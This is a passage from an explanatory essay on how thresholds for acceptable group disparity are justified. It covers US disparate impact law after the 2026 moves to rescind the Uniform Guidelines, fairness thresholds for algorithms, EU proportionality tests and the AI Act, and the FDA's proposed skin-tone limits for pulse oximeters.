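The government's point about incentives is harder to dismiss, because Raghavan and Kim, who do not oppose disparate impact law, also describe employers who shape their practices to avoid a prima facie case. But this falls short of hiring by quota, and *Ricci* already gives employers a strong reason not to throw out results merely because they show a gap between groups.

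The opinion could also create a new problem for anyone who tries to make a model fairer. The Office maintains that even a racially neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a vendor who removes data from a model to close a racial gap may be breaking the law. A firm that measures such a gap could then face legal risk whether or not it tries to close it.

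### What has changed and what still binds employers

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the successor to the Civil Service Commission, was the first agency to act on the opinion with respect to the Uniform Guidelines. It removed references to them from federal hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection procedures be job-related and professionally developed. The change took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, and has limited practical effect on private employers.

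*The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the EEOC's plan to rescind its own version in two parts. The first part contains the agency's interpretation of the law, including the framework for validation. The agenda projected a final rule rescinding this part for November 2026, effective January 2027, and the EEOC had not invited public comments. The second part requires employers to keep records of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC has to propose rescinding this part and consider comments before it can do so. The difference probably reflects the limits of the agency's power, because the EEOC (2026) says it can issue binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

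Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by the start of December. The agency has moved faster on related documents. Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that it voted on 8 October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. The EEOC also wants to stop collecting annual reports on the make-up of private workforces.

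None of this changes Title VII. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind the courts, and only Congress can repeal the three-step procedure it enacted in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter than federal law. Precedents such as *Watson* and *Jones* still stand, so a plaintiff can build a prima facie case on a statistically significant gap. The EEOC's rescission wouldn't bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines in 1978.

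If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, employers may even lose a recognised method for defending a test, one that courts have long accepted. An employer whose test has a large impact would still have to justify it in court, but without official guidance on how to do so. The National Law Review article therefore advises employers to keep their validation records, because judges may continue to apply the same principles after the withdrawal.

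## On what grounds a threshold for acceptable disparity could be justified

Anyone who measures a disparity still has to decide whether it is large enough to act on, even if US agencies withdraw the figure of 0.8. Regoli and colleagues call this the threshold problem. They ask, for example, whether a 10 per cent difference between men's and women's acceptance rates is fair enough, and list this among the questions society has yet to answer.

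A sceptic could argue that it has no answer:

1. Disparity is continuous. A gap can be 4.9 points, 5 points or 5.1.
2. No point on the scale marks a moral change. If a gap of 5.1 points is wrong, so is one of 4.9.
3. Every threshold is therefore arbitrary.
4. An arbitrary line cannot justify action against anyone.

Disparity is effectively continuous. In a group of 1,000 applicants, the selection rate moves in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and no sensible threshold depends on steps that small. It is also hard to name a point, except perhaps zero, at which a gap suddenly becomes wrong. Gaps can still differ morally, just as a heap of sand differs from a few scattered grains even though no single grain turns one into the other.

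A threshold can be justified even if nothing changes abruptly at that point. Suppose the harm from ignoring a gap rises smoothly with its size, while the burden of investigating is the same for every gap. Investigation is then worthwhile only when the gap is large enough for the harm to exceed the burden, so the threshold should be set at the size where the two are equal.

The word "arbitrary" is also ambiguous. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary in the sense that 17 or 19 would have worked about as well, but there are good reasons not to set it at 4 or 40. A disparity threshold could be arbitrary in this mild sense and still be far better than most other figures.

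### Triggers and verdicts

Whether a somewhat arbitrary threshold can justify action depends on the action. Suppose two employers have impact ratios of 0.79 and 0.81. A regulator that fines only the first owes it an explanation of how the two cases differ, but can't give one. If the regulator instead asks the first employer for evidence that its test works, the threshold only needs to be a sensible way to divide staff time. The employer can then settle the matter with a good reply. Raghavan and Kim see the prima facie case in American discrimination law as this kind of trigger for further inquiry.

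The sceptic can fairly reply that if the regulator never investigates the employer with a ratio of 0.81, nobody reviews the cases of the people that employer wrongly rejected. For them, the trigger has the same effect as a verdict. A regulator can reduce this problem by checking some employers at random and by following up complaints whatever the ratio. An inquiry can also be expensive, as validation was under the Uniform Guidelines, so even the level of a trigger needs some justification. There are five main candidates.

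### Convention

People may use a figure simply because others already use it. The four-fifths rule is the famous case, but educational testing has a better-designed one. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, checks each question on a test for differential item functioning. It compares people from two groups who got the same total score, and looks at whether they were equally likely to answer that question correctly. The usual measure is

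$$D = -2.35 \ln \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the odds of a correct answer in the reference group divided by the odds in the other group, pooled over all score levels. ETS then sorts the questions into three bands:

- **A (negligible):** $D$ is smaller than 1 in size, or not significantly different from zero.
- **B (moderate):** everything between A and C.
- **C (large):** $D$ is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.

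If half of the reference group answers a question correctly, a $D$ of magnitude 1 means about 40 per cent of equally able people in the other group do, and a magnitude of 1.5 means about 35 per cent do. On an easy question that 90 per cent of the reference group gets right, the figures are about 85 and 83 per cent. Test developers prefer questions from band A and use those in band C only when they are essential to the test.

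The bands require a gap to be both large enough and statistically significant, and they set different responses for moderate and large gaps. But there is no statistical or ethical reason to put the cutoffs at exactly 1 and 1.5. Because the method compares people with equal total scores, it would also put no questions in band C if every question on a test were equally unfair to one group.

A fixed disparity threshold can be justified as a convention even if another value would work as well, just as drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use, though either side will do. It stops firms from choosing a threshold after seeing their results, and it lets a regulator compare one year with the next. These benefits are a good reason to keep a tolerable threshold that people already use, but a poor reason to carry it into a new field, as developers did when they applied 0.8 to error rates.

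### Chance

A regulator could instead act on any gap that chance alone would rarely produce. This threshold sets the expected rate of false alarms. At the 5 per cent level, a regulator that tests 1,000 employers who treat both sexes alike will ask about 50 of them to explain a gap that arose by chance.

Large employers can fail a statistical significance test over trivial gaps, while small employers can pass it despite serious ones. Even with equal sample sizes, the test is stricter at some selection rates than at others. Raghavan and Kim point out that selection rates of 0.1 and 5.1 per cent are easier to tell apart than rates of 50 and 55 per cent, although the gap is five percentage points in both cases. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, an auditor would need very roughly 150 applicants from each group in the first case and 1,560 in the second.

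A defender can reply that a test for chance was only meant to be a first step, since there is little point in arguing over the causes of a gap that may not exist. That seems right, and it means that the possibility of chance can justify a minimum standard of evidence but not a limit on the size of the gap.

### Harm

The most direct reason to act on a gap is that it hurts people. A five-point gap could be trivial in a system that recommends films but lethal in one that detects tumours. The harm also depends on who gets the decision. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that a loan benefits someone who can repay it and harms someone who will default, so a gap in approval rates is not the same as a gap in benefit.

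If a threshold only triggers an inquiry, we can work out where to set it. As an invented example, suppose the hiring firm has records of many earlier models, a fifth of which had a fault that harmed applicants in one group and that an inquiry would have found. The measured gap averaged 10 points among the faulty models and 2 points among the sound ones. In both cases, the gaps were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points.

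Let $C$ be the cost of a needless inquiry into a sound model, and $H$ the cost of missing a fault (the harm an inquiry would have prevented, less the cost of the inquiry). If $p$ is the probability that a model with gap $g$ is faulty, the firm should investigate when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Before anyone measures the gap, the odds of a fault are 1 to 4. A gap of $g$ is $e^{(g-6)/2}$ times as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one, so the odds become $\tfrac{1}{4}e^{(g-6)/2}$. Setting this equal to $C/H$ and solving for $g$ gives the best trigger point:

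$$g^* = 6 + 2\ln\left(\frac{4C}{H}\right).$$

| | Missed harm costs $40,000 | Missed harm costs $200,000 | Missed harm costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless inquiry costs $10,000 | 6.0 points | 2.8 points | −0.4 points |
| Needless inquiry costs $40,000 | 8.8 points | 5.6 points | 2.3 points |

The trigger point is higher when inquiries cost more and lower when missed harms cost more. In the top right cell it is below zero, so the firm should investigate even a model with no measured gap. The trigger point also depends on the base rate of faults. If only one model in twenty were faulty, every figure in the table would rise by about three points.

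The calculation also shows how far a threshold can be moved before the total cost rises much. With the costs in the top left cell, a trigger at 6 points leads to about 13 needless inquiries and 3 missed faults for every 100 models, at a total cost of $254,000. Moving it to 5 points raises the cost only to $266,000, so the sceptic is right that 6 is barely better than 5. But moving it to 12 points more than doubles the cost, to $558,000.

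An obvious objection is that nobody can put a price on wrongly rejecting an applicant. The firm also pays for the inquiry, while applicants bear the harm if a problem is missed. A firm left to itself will therefore count mainly its own costs and set the threshold for an inquiry too high.

Setting a threshold means trading missed harms against needless inquiries, even if the organisation never states how bad it considers each. In this example, a firm that investigates only above 12 points is behaving as if a needless inquiry were five times as bad as a missed harm. The firm may not have noticed this, and it would probably struggle to defend that ratio to the people it rejects. The calculation is therefore useful even when the inputs are rough, because it shows the assumptions behind a threshold. It does require some evidence about how often gaps of a given size turn out to reflect a fault.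 An organisation that has never investigated a gap won't have that evidence, so it should start with a low threshold and revise it.

### A feasible alternative

A disparity can be judged by how easily it could have been avoided. On this view, it is unacceptable when another available method would serve the same purpose about as well with less disparity. This standard requires no fixed number, so an eleven-point gap could be acceptable at one firm and indefensible at another that had such a method available.

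In the last step of a disparate impact case under American law, a plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the defendant's legitimate needs, though Raghavan and Kim note that very few plaintiffs win this way. Machine learning research has made this approach much more promising by showing that most prediction tasks have many equally accurate models that make their mistakes on different people, a phenomenon called model multiplicity.

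Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and 25 of each are suitable. One model wrongly picks 10 unsuitable men and wrongly rejects 10 suitable women, so it selects 70 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. A second model makes five mistakes of each kind in each group, so it selects half of the men and half of the women. Both models make 20 mistakes in 100 decisions, so both are 80 per cent accurate.

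Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a firm can hardly call a model "necessary" if it could have found an equally good one with less disparity. They want the law to require a reasonable search before a firm deploys a model with unequal effects. The firm's developers already try many versions to improve accuracy and could compare disparities as they go, while rejected applicants lack the firm's data and modelling tools. The idea has a precedent in *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), in which a federal appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975, however, the Supreme Court described it as the complaining party's task to show that one did.

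The lender Upstart let an independent monitor examine its lending model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates than white applicants, and that the gap was both statistically and practically significant. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs and different training settings. Black and colleagues report that this fairly limited search found models with less disparity and comparable performance.

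Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how far this can go. A firm might object that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. They prove that the conflict begins only at very high accuracy. Measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus $\lambda$ times its false positive rate, where $\lambda$ reflects how bad false positives are. If group 1 has the higher share of suitable people, some rule with equal selection rates is at least as useful as the firm's model whenever the model's usefulness is no higher than

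$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1 - b_2).$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the shares of each group who are suitable. With 1,000 people in each group, shares of 50 and 40 per cent, and $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 0.91. A model that picks 80 per cent of suitable people and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones scores 0.6, so the firm can't claim that its disparity is mathematically unavoidable. The firm may still be unable to find the better rule, because the proof allows rules that only someone who already knew every outcome could write down.

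Finding the best alternative is computationally intractable in general, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently find one that is nearly as good. They also tried a crude search on the Adult census dataset, retraining a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the data and keeping the version with the least disparity on separate evaluation data. On fresh test data, disparity fell on average and the model stayed just as useful.

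Laufer and colleagues' most awkward result for this ground is that, if no two applicants are identical, some rule is always perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. The rule can memorise the right answers for the first dataset and select everybody in the second. A plaintiff who knows both datasets can therefore always produce an "alternative" that looks better than the firm's model but would be useless on new applicants. They conclude that the definition can't be purely numerical, and would require that someone can *reasonably project* the alternative to be at least as accurate and to have significantly less disparity. A court would have to judge, for instance, whether a plaintiff's huge neural network would work as well on new applicants as the firm's simple formula.

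The timing of the evidence matters too. Suppose two models look identical before deployment, the firm picks one, and a year of real applicants shows that the other would have produced less disparity. Laufer and colleagues think a court should judge the firm's past conduct on the data it had at the time. The new data are the best guide for choosing a better model from now on, so a gap can justify changing the model even if nobody is to blame for it.

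The comparison also needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide how much accuracy or money the firm must give up. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". The court in *Lorillard* thought that extra administrative cost was no excuse. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest income. Asking how much cost is too much, instead of how much disparity, is progress because a firm can measure its costs and a court can ask to see them.

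A harder objection is that a terrible gap would count as acceptable if nobody could think of anything better. Not using a model is always one of the alternatives, which partly answers this. But whether a firm should abandon a useful system depends on how much harm the system does and how much its purpose matters, so comparing alternatives can't replace the judgement about harm.

### Agreement by a legitimate procedure

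If reasonable people disagree about how to weigh these things, the justification for a threshold may depend on who sets it and how. Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, treats the choice as political and borrows the "accountability for reasonableness" framework, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised for deciding which treatments a health system should pay for. The framework requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, rely on considerations that the people affected can accept as relevant, and allow appeals and revisions. It also requires someone to enforce these conditions.

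A fair procedure can still produce a bad threshold, because the people most affected by a disparity are often a minority and can be outvoted. Justifying a threshold by agreement is also circular, because participants need reasons to prefer one figure to another before they have agreed on any.

Both objections are serious if the procedure alone has to set the threshold, but they matter less if harm and feasibility have already narrowed the choice. In the calculation above, anything from 5 to 7 points cost about the same, and a panel that included rejected applicants could choose within that range without proving that 6 was correct. The panel would also judge how bad a missed harm is better than the firm would. The right to appeal matters most, because it lets people challenge a threshold that turns out to protect the firm more than them.

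### Zero as a threshold

Zero disparity is the only threshold that doesn't look arbitrary. Equality differs in kind from inequality, so a strict egalitarian could argue that there is a moral change at zero and allow no disparity at all.

Measured results can't be required to show a gap of exactly zero, because chance alone can produce a difference, and correct decisions can produce unequal error rates. But suppose neither explains the gap. A cancer screening model detects 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 75 per cent in another. Its developers can't improve it for the second group, but they can close the gap by making it worse for the first. The model would then miss 15 more of every hundred people with cancer in the first group, without helping anyone in the second.

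Weerts and colleagues trace this levelling-down objection to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it applies to much actual practice. Most researchers define fairness as reducing gaps between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible, so an algorithm will reduce a gap in whatever way loses the least accuracy. This often makes the better-served group, or even every group, worse off. They think the field adopted strict egalitarianism by default, without arguing for it.

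Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value equality alongside other things such as health. Their standard reply is that levelling down makes the screening programme better in one respect but much worse overall, so they can oppose it without giving up on equality. Other egalitarians care less about the pattern of outcomes than about how it arose. If the model fails the second group because its developers never bothered to collect data on them, those people have a complaint however well the model works for the first group.

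The objection also depends on what the model distributes. Cancer detection isn't scarce in the relevant sense, because finding one person's tumour doesn't stop a doctor from finding another's. Interviews usually are scarce. If a firm with 100 interview slots selects fewer men, it can give the freed slots to women, so lowering the men's selection rate lets it raise the women's. Temporarily switching off a good system could even be defensible if nothing else would make its supplier fix it for the people it fails. But that argument requires evidence that the supplier will respond, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers in the field don't do the measurement or analysis that would justify levelling down.

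One proposal is to set a minimum level of performance for every group. If the minimum detection rate were 85 per cent, the screening model would fail because its detection rate for the second group is 75 per cent. Lowering the first group's rate would not help it pass. A model with rates of 99 and 86 per cent would pass despite a 13-point gap.

Setting a minimum detection rate for every group removes the incentive to level down, and for services like screening it seems clearly better than limiting the gap between groups. The sceptic's objection still applies, since detection rates are continuous too and somebody has to choose the 85%. But a minimum rate is easier to justify than a maximum gap, for example by comparing it with the share of cancers doctors find without the model.

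### When the threshold becomes a target

A threshold can be well justified and still stop working once people know about it. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Raghavan and Kim apply the idea to tests that compare selection rates. A court uses such a test to examine what happened to real applicants, but a developer who uses it as a goal can search for any model that passes. A model that picks people at random passes easily.

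The developer can also change the test data instead of the model. Suppose a model selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women in the test data, an impact ratio of 0.67. The developer adds 40 well-qualified women to the data, and the model selects 24 of them. The women's rate rises to 64 out of 240, or 27 per cent, and the ratio rises to 0.89. The model now passes the four-fifths rule, although no real applicant's chances have changed.

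If the threshold depends on statistical significance, the firm can use fewer applicants, since a small sample rarely gives a significant result. It can also redefine the pool. Raghavan and Kim imagine a tool that recommends the ten best candidates on a recruitment website to an employer. Nobody has applied for the job, so the firm can pick whichever comparison group makes the result look best, whether that is everyone on the site, people in the same industry, or only those it considers qualified.

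Honest firms face a similar problem. A model that selects men and women at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A regulator can't fix this by keeping one standard dataset, because different models take different inputs, such as video interviews or questionnaires.

Optimising for a threshold can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. A lender required to equalise approval rates may find it easiest to approve more applicants from the disadvantaged group with little regard for whether they can repay. Weerts and colleagues conclude that enforcing a fairness metric often fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated it.

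Raghavan and Kim would make gaming harder by requiring several tests that fail in different ways. Biased records can't distort a comparison of selection rates. Checks of accuracy and calibration within each group rely on those records, but they catch a random model. Raghavan and Kim would also require firms to disclose how they chose the data, the pool and the cutoff. Above all, they think passing an audit should never protect a firm from later legal challenge, because guaranteed immunity would make manipulating the audit very profitable.

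It would be better to publish the threshold and let somebody other than the firm choose the data than to keep the threshold secret. Secrecy would make the threshold harder to game, but it would also violate the demand that decision-makers publish their reasons, and employers could fairly complain that they had no way to comply.

### Proportionality in European law

European law on indirect discrimination mostly sets no numerical threshold. Under the EU's 2006 directive on sex discrimination in employment, quoted by Regoli and colleagues, a neutral-looking practice is indirect discrimination if it would put one sex at "a particular disadvantage", unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The UK's Equality Act 2010 allows such a practice if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

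The test would apply to the hiring firm roughly as follows. Choosing suitable staff efficiently is a legitimate aim. The model is an appropriate means only if it identifies suitable people, and a necessary one only if no less harmful method would do the job, which again requires comparing it with alternatives. Courts may then ask whether the model's benefit is worth the disadvantage it causes. The firm could fail the test over a small gap that served no purpose, or pass with a large one if its aim was important and no better method was available.

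Courts still have to decide what counts as a "particular disadvantage", and they can use figures to do so. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the condition. The Court thought this gap didn't look large enough on its face, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by a majority that the gap was persistent enough, but accepted the government's justification. Both courts treated the gap's duration as evidence, which a fixed threshold would have excluded.

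Because the test is flexible, a developer can't know in advance what a court will accept. The test can also become too easy to satisfy. Regoli and colleagues warn that if a firm may use any variable that improves its predictions, hardly anything will count as indirect discrimination. This lax reading has some popular appeal. They cite surveys of 2,157 people by Albach and Wright, in which respondents largely judged a variable fair if it was relevant or made the model more accurate. The best defence against the lax reading is to insist that the variable be "necessary", because a variable can improve predictions slightly and still be easy to do without.

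Reviewers can use a numerical threshold together with a proportionality test, the threshold to choose which practices to examine and the test to decide what to do about them. Problems arise when they use the threshold instead of the test to make the second decision.

### The EU's AI Act and its draft standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes hiring software as high-risk. It requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. They must also test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify these thresholds, including any for disparity, so providers set their own, but they must do so before seeing the test results.

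The detail is supposed to come from technical standards, which the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. A provider can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following a harmonised standard. Progress has been slow. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), their committee finished its draft on risk management in December 2025. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May 2026.

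The most relevant standard is *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), which DIN, the German standards body, lists as a draft for November 2026. According to its official summary, it will set requirements for assessing and treating bias, but the summary mentions no numerical limit. The standard's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording suggests firms will have considerable influence over which disparities count.

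*Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, doubts that such committees can do the job, since even technical experts disagree about what bias is, and questions their legitimacy. If the final standard did contain a figure, it could easily become Europe's equivalent of the 0.8 threshold, and firms would have a strong incentive to optimise for it. If the standard leaves the figure to providers, it will matter a good deal whether they must explain their choice to anyone outside the firm. In either case, the older equality directives continue to apply, so a firm whose system meets the standard could still lose a discrimination case.

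## Three cases in which officials judged a measured gap

Officials who must approve a real device or model have to decide what gap to accept. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed numerical limits on how differently a medical sensor may perform on light and dark skin. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and the city of Amsterdam each built a model to pick out suspicious benefit applications, and each found that the model's mistakes affected some groups more than others. The department kept its model, but Amsterdam gave its up.

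### How a pulse oximeter goes wrong

A pulse oximeter is a sensor that clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the oxygen carried by haemoglobin in the blood as a percentage of the most it could carry. Measuring saturation directly requires drawing blood from an artery, which is slower and more painful, so hospitals and patients at home rely on the sensor.

The sensor shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs more infrared and lets more red through. Haemoglobin without oxygen does the opposite, so the balance between the two colours depends on the oxygen saturation. Skin and bone absorb light too, but their effect should cancel out because the sensor compares the light it receives at the peak of each pulse, when the arteries swell, with the light it receives between pulses. If melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, blocks half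 of the red light, it blocks half at both moments and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

In practice the effect doesn't cancel completely, according to the FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. Melanin absorbs shorter wavelengths more strongly, and ordinary light sources emit a spread of wavelengths, so melanin may change the mix of light that gets through. The FDA lists lasers among the possible remedies. Poor circulation seems to make the problem worse, because it weakens the pulse that the sensor needs. But in an article republished by Medical Brief as *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues, some of whom test oximeters at the University of California, San Francisco, say researchers still disagree about exactly how skin interferes and why it affects only some oximeters.

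A reading that is too high is dangerous because it makes a patient who is short of oxygen appear to be fine. The FDA's *Approach for Improving the Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeter Devices*, a discussion paper from November 2023, cites a 2020 study in which oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment for the campaign group Public Citizen, summarises a later review of 15 studies and 207,464 patients, which put the excess at 67 per cent, or a little over three percentage points. Studies from the Covid pandemic linked such errors to delays in giving oxygen and drugs, and to more organ failure and death.

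Much of this evidence came from studies that compared patients by race and gave little detail about which oximeter was used. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, instead measured the skin colour of 903 intensive care patients in England and tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service had supplied to people with Covid at home. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the model.

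This matters because the health service told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94 or lower. Martin and colleagues looked at patients whose true saturation was 92 or lower and counted the readings above 94, which were too high to prompt a call to a doctor under that advice. Across the five models, these made up 1.2 to 26.9 per cent of readings on light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 per cent on dark skin.

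Small errors matter this much because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92, and an oximeter's readings average 92 with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16 per cent of readings will be above 94. If the oximeter reads 1.4 points higher on dark skin, about 38 per cent of readings for a patient with dark skin and the same true saturation will be above 94.

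The devices performed better on dark skin in some ways. False alarms were rarer, and at high saturations, where all five models read too low, the upward shift brought readings closer to the truth. A summary averaged over all saturations could easily have shown no disparity.

### The limits in the draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, issued in January 2025, recommends that a manufacturer test each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy volunteers. Researchers lower the volunteers' oxygen in stages in a laboratory, to as little as 70 per cent saturation, and compare at least 3,000 readings with blood samples. The oximeter should meet three criteria, in which "bias" means the average of the reading minus the true saturation.

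1. The root mean square error over all volunteers is below 3 points.
2. Researchers sort the volunteers into light, medium and dark groups. The largest difference in bias between any two groups is below 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85 per cent, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85 per cent.
3. The same two limits apply to the change in bias over 100 degrees on a skin colour scale that runs from light to dark.

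The second criterion is a max-min difference across exactly three groups. Each group must contain at least a quarter of the volunteers, so a manufacturer can't create or remove a gap by redrawing the groups.

The first criterion resembles the FDA's existing advice, which dates from 2013, and it is a poor way to detect a disparity. The root mean square error combines the bias with the random scatter of the readings:

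$$A_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{scatter}^2}.$$

If the scatter is 2.5 points, an oximeter with no bias on light skin has a root mean square error of 2.5 points. A bias of 1.4 points on dark skin raises the error there to only 2.9, so the oximeter passes for both groups. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern in root mean square error by skin tone among their patients, even though the oximeters missed far more cases on dark skin.

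The limits of 1.5 and 3.5 first appeared in the 2023 discussion paper, but the draft made them much harder to meet. In 2023 the FDA suggested that the estimated difference should be below the limit. The draft requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to be below it, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If the margin of error is 0.8 points, for example, the measured difference must be under 0.7 to meet the 1.5 limit.

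### Where the figures came from

In 2023 the FDA justified the two limits by citing "current limits of the pulse oximeter technology". In other words, it chose limits it thought good oximeters could meet. The draft's list of criteria repeats the figures without giving a further reason. Lipnick and colleagues say the limits rest largely on several assumptions and preliminary data from only one or two oximeters.

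The looser limit at low saturations presumably has the same origin, because laboratory studies find larger skin-tone differences there. One could also argue that errors do less harm at low saturations. A patient whose true saturation is 75% is in obvious danger even if the oximeter shows 78%, but near 94% a one-point error can determine whether someone calls a doctor.

The 1.5-point limit is much harder to defend on grounds of harm than on grounds of feasibility. Martin and colleagues note that differences of this size were at the upper end of what they found and were accompanied by large differences in missed cases. They suggest that regulators may need stricter criteria. A tighter limit would protect more patients with dark skin if manufacturers could meet it, but it could also leave hospitals with few approved devices.

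### Measuring skin tone instead of race

The FDA would group volunteers by skin tone because melanin is the suspected cause of the error, and people in the same racial category can have very different amounts of it. The agency wants researchers to assess each volunteer's skin in two ways.

An assessor first compares the volunteer's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. The FDA's three groups are shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. In a test, agreement among assessors from around the world was 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

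A colour meter then measures the skin where the sensor sits. It gives the lightness $L^*$, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and the yellowness $b^*$, from which researchers calculate the individual typology angle:

$$\text{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right).$$

Light skin with $L^* = 70$ and $b^* = 20$ has an angle of 45 degrees, and dark skin with $L^* = 30$ and $b^* = 15$ has an angle of −53 degrees. In skin samples, the angle correlates strongly with the amount of melanin. The 100 degrees in the third criterion is slightly more than the difference in angle between the typical light-skinned and dark-skinned patients in Martin and colleagues' study.

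Researchers use the chart on the forehead, where pigmentation varies widely, to help them recruit a varied group. The meter measures the pigment that the light passes through. The FDA decided not to sort the angles into groups for its analysis because people near a boundary could be put in the wrong group, so the third criterion treats skin colour as continuous.

The agency still wants manufacturers to recruit people of different races and ethnicities and to record this information, because nobody knows whether oximeters perform differently on people of different races who have the same skin tone.

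The main objection to the chart is that a person has to judge the shade. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, a study of 34 volunteers, found that another common skin-colour scale often classed people as dark when the meter did not. The Monk scale may be better, but Lipnick and colleagues point out that an assessor's conscious or unconscious bias can affect any such scale. The draft requires a low meter reading from only half of the darkest group, so a study of 150 people could qualify with 19 whose skin is dark by the meter. Lipnick's group would define all three groups by the meter, as the drafters of a new international standard propose.

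### Objections to the size of the test

The 2023 proposal called for 24 volunteers. Healthcare Dive reported that members of the FDA's advisory panel wanted larger trials, and that its consumer representative called 24 the "bare minimum". The FDA raised the number to 150 in the draft. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the manufacturers' trade association, MDMA, called the new figure arbitrary. MDMA said that the FDA had derived 150 from data on one borderline oximeter, without a detailed statistical justification, and that the international standard recommends 24.

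Lipnick and colleagues make a better version of this complaint. Showing that a gap is small takes fewer volunteers with a precise oximeter than with an erratic one, so no single sample size suits every device. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could soon run studies of 150 people, which could raise prices and leave poorer hospitals with fewer oximeters. They would let a manufacturer start with fewer volunteers and add more if the results were unclear. The draft mentions such designs but sets no clear minimum.

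They also object that the draft does not address hand warming. Manufacturers often warm volunteers' hands before a test, which improves blood flow and may hide a difference between skin tones. An oximeter could then meet both limits in the laboratory and fail on a cold patient.

The FDA's draft would let the label of a device that passed state that it performs comparably across skin tones. Abrams, arguing from the other side, wanted the label to give the measured difference between very light and very dark skin, so that doctors could see how large it was. Public Citizen also urged recalls of the worst oximeters already on sale. Of 33 devices tested in San Francisco, 13 did not meet the FDA's 2013 accuracy standard, and expensive ones were not reliably better than cheap ones.

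*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) gives some idea of how existing devices would perform under the new criteria. Researchers tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults at oxygen saturations from 70 to 100 per cent, with at least 24 people per oximeter and at least a quarter of them with dark skin. They assessed the results against four sets of criteria, basing the new ones on what regulators had shared when the study was designed.

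| Criteria, with 24 volunteers | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| International standard, 2017 (error up to 4 points) | 28 |
| FDA guidance, 2013 (error up to 3 points) | 22 |
| Expected international standard (error and skin-tone difference) | 21 |
| Expected FDA criteria | 1 |

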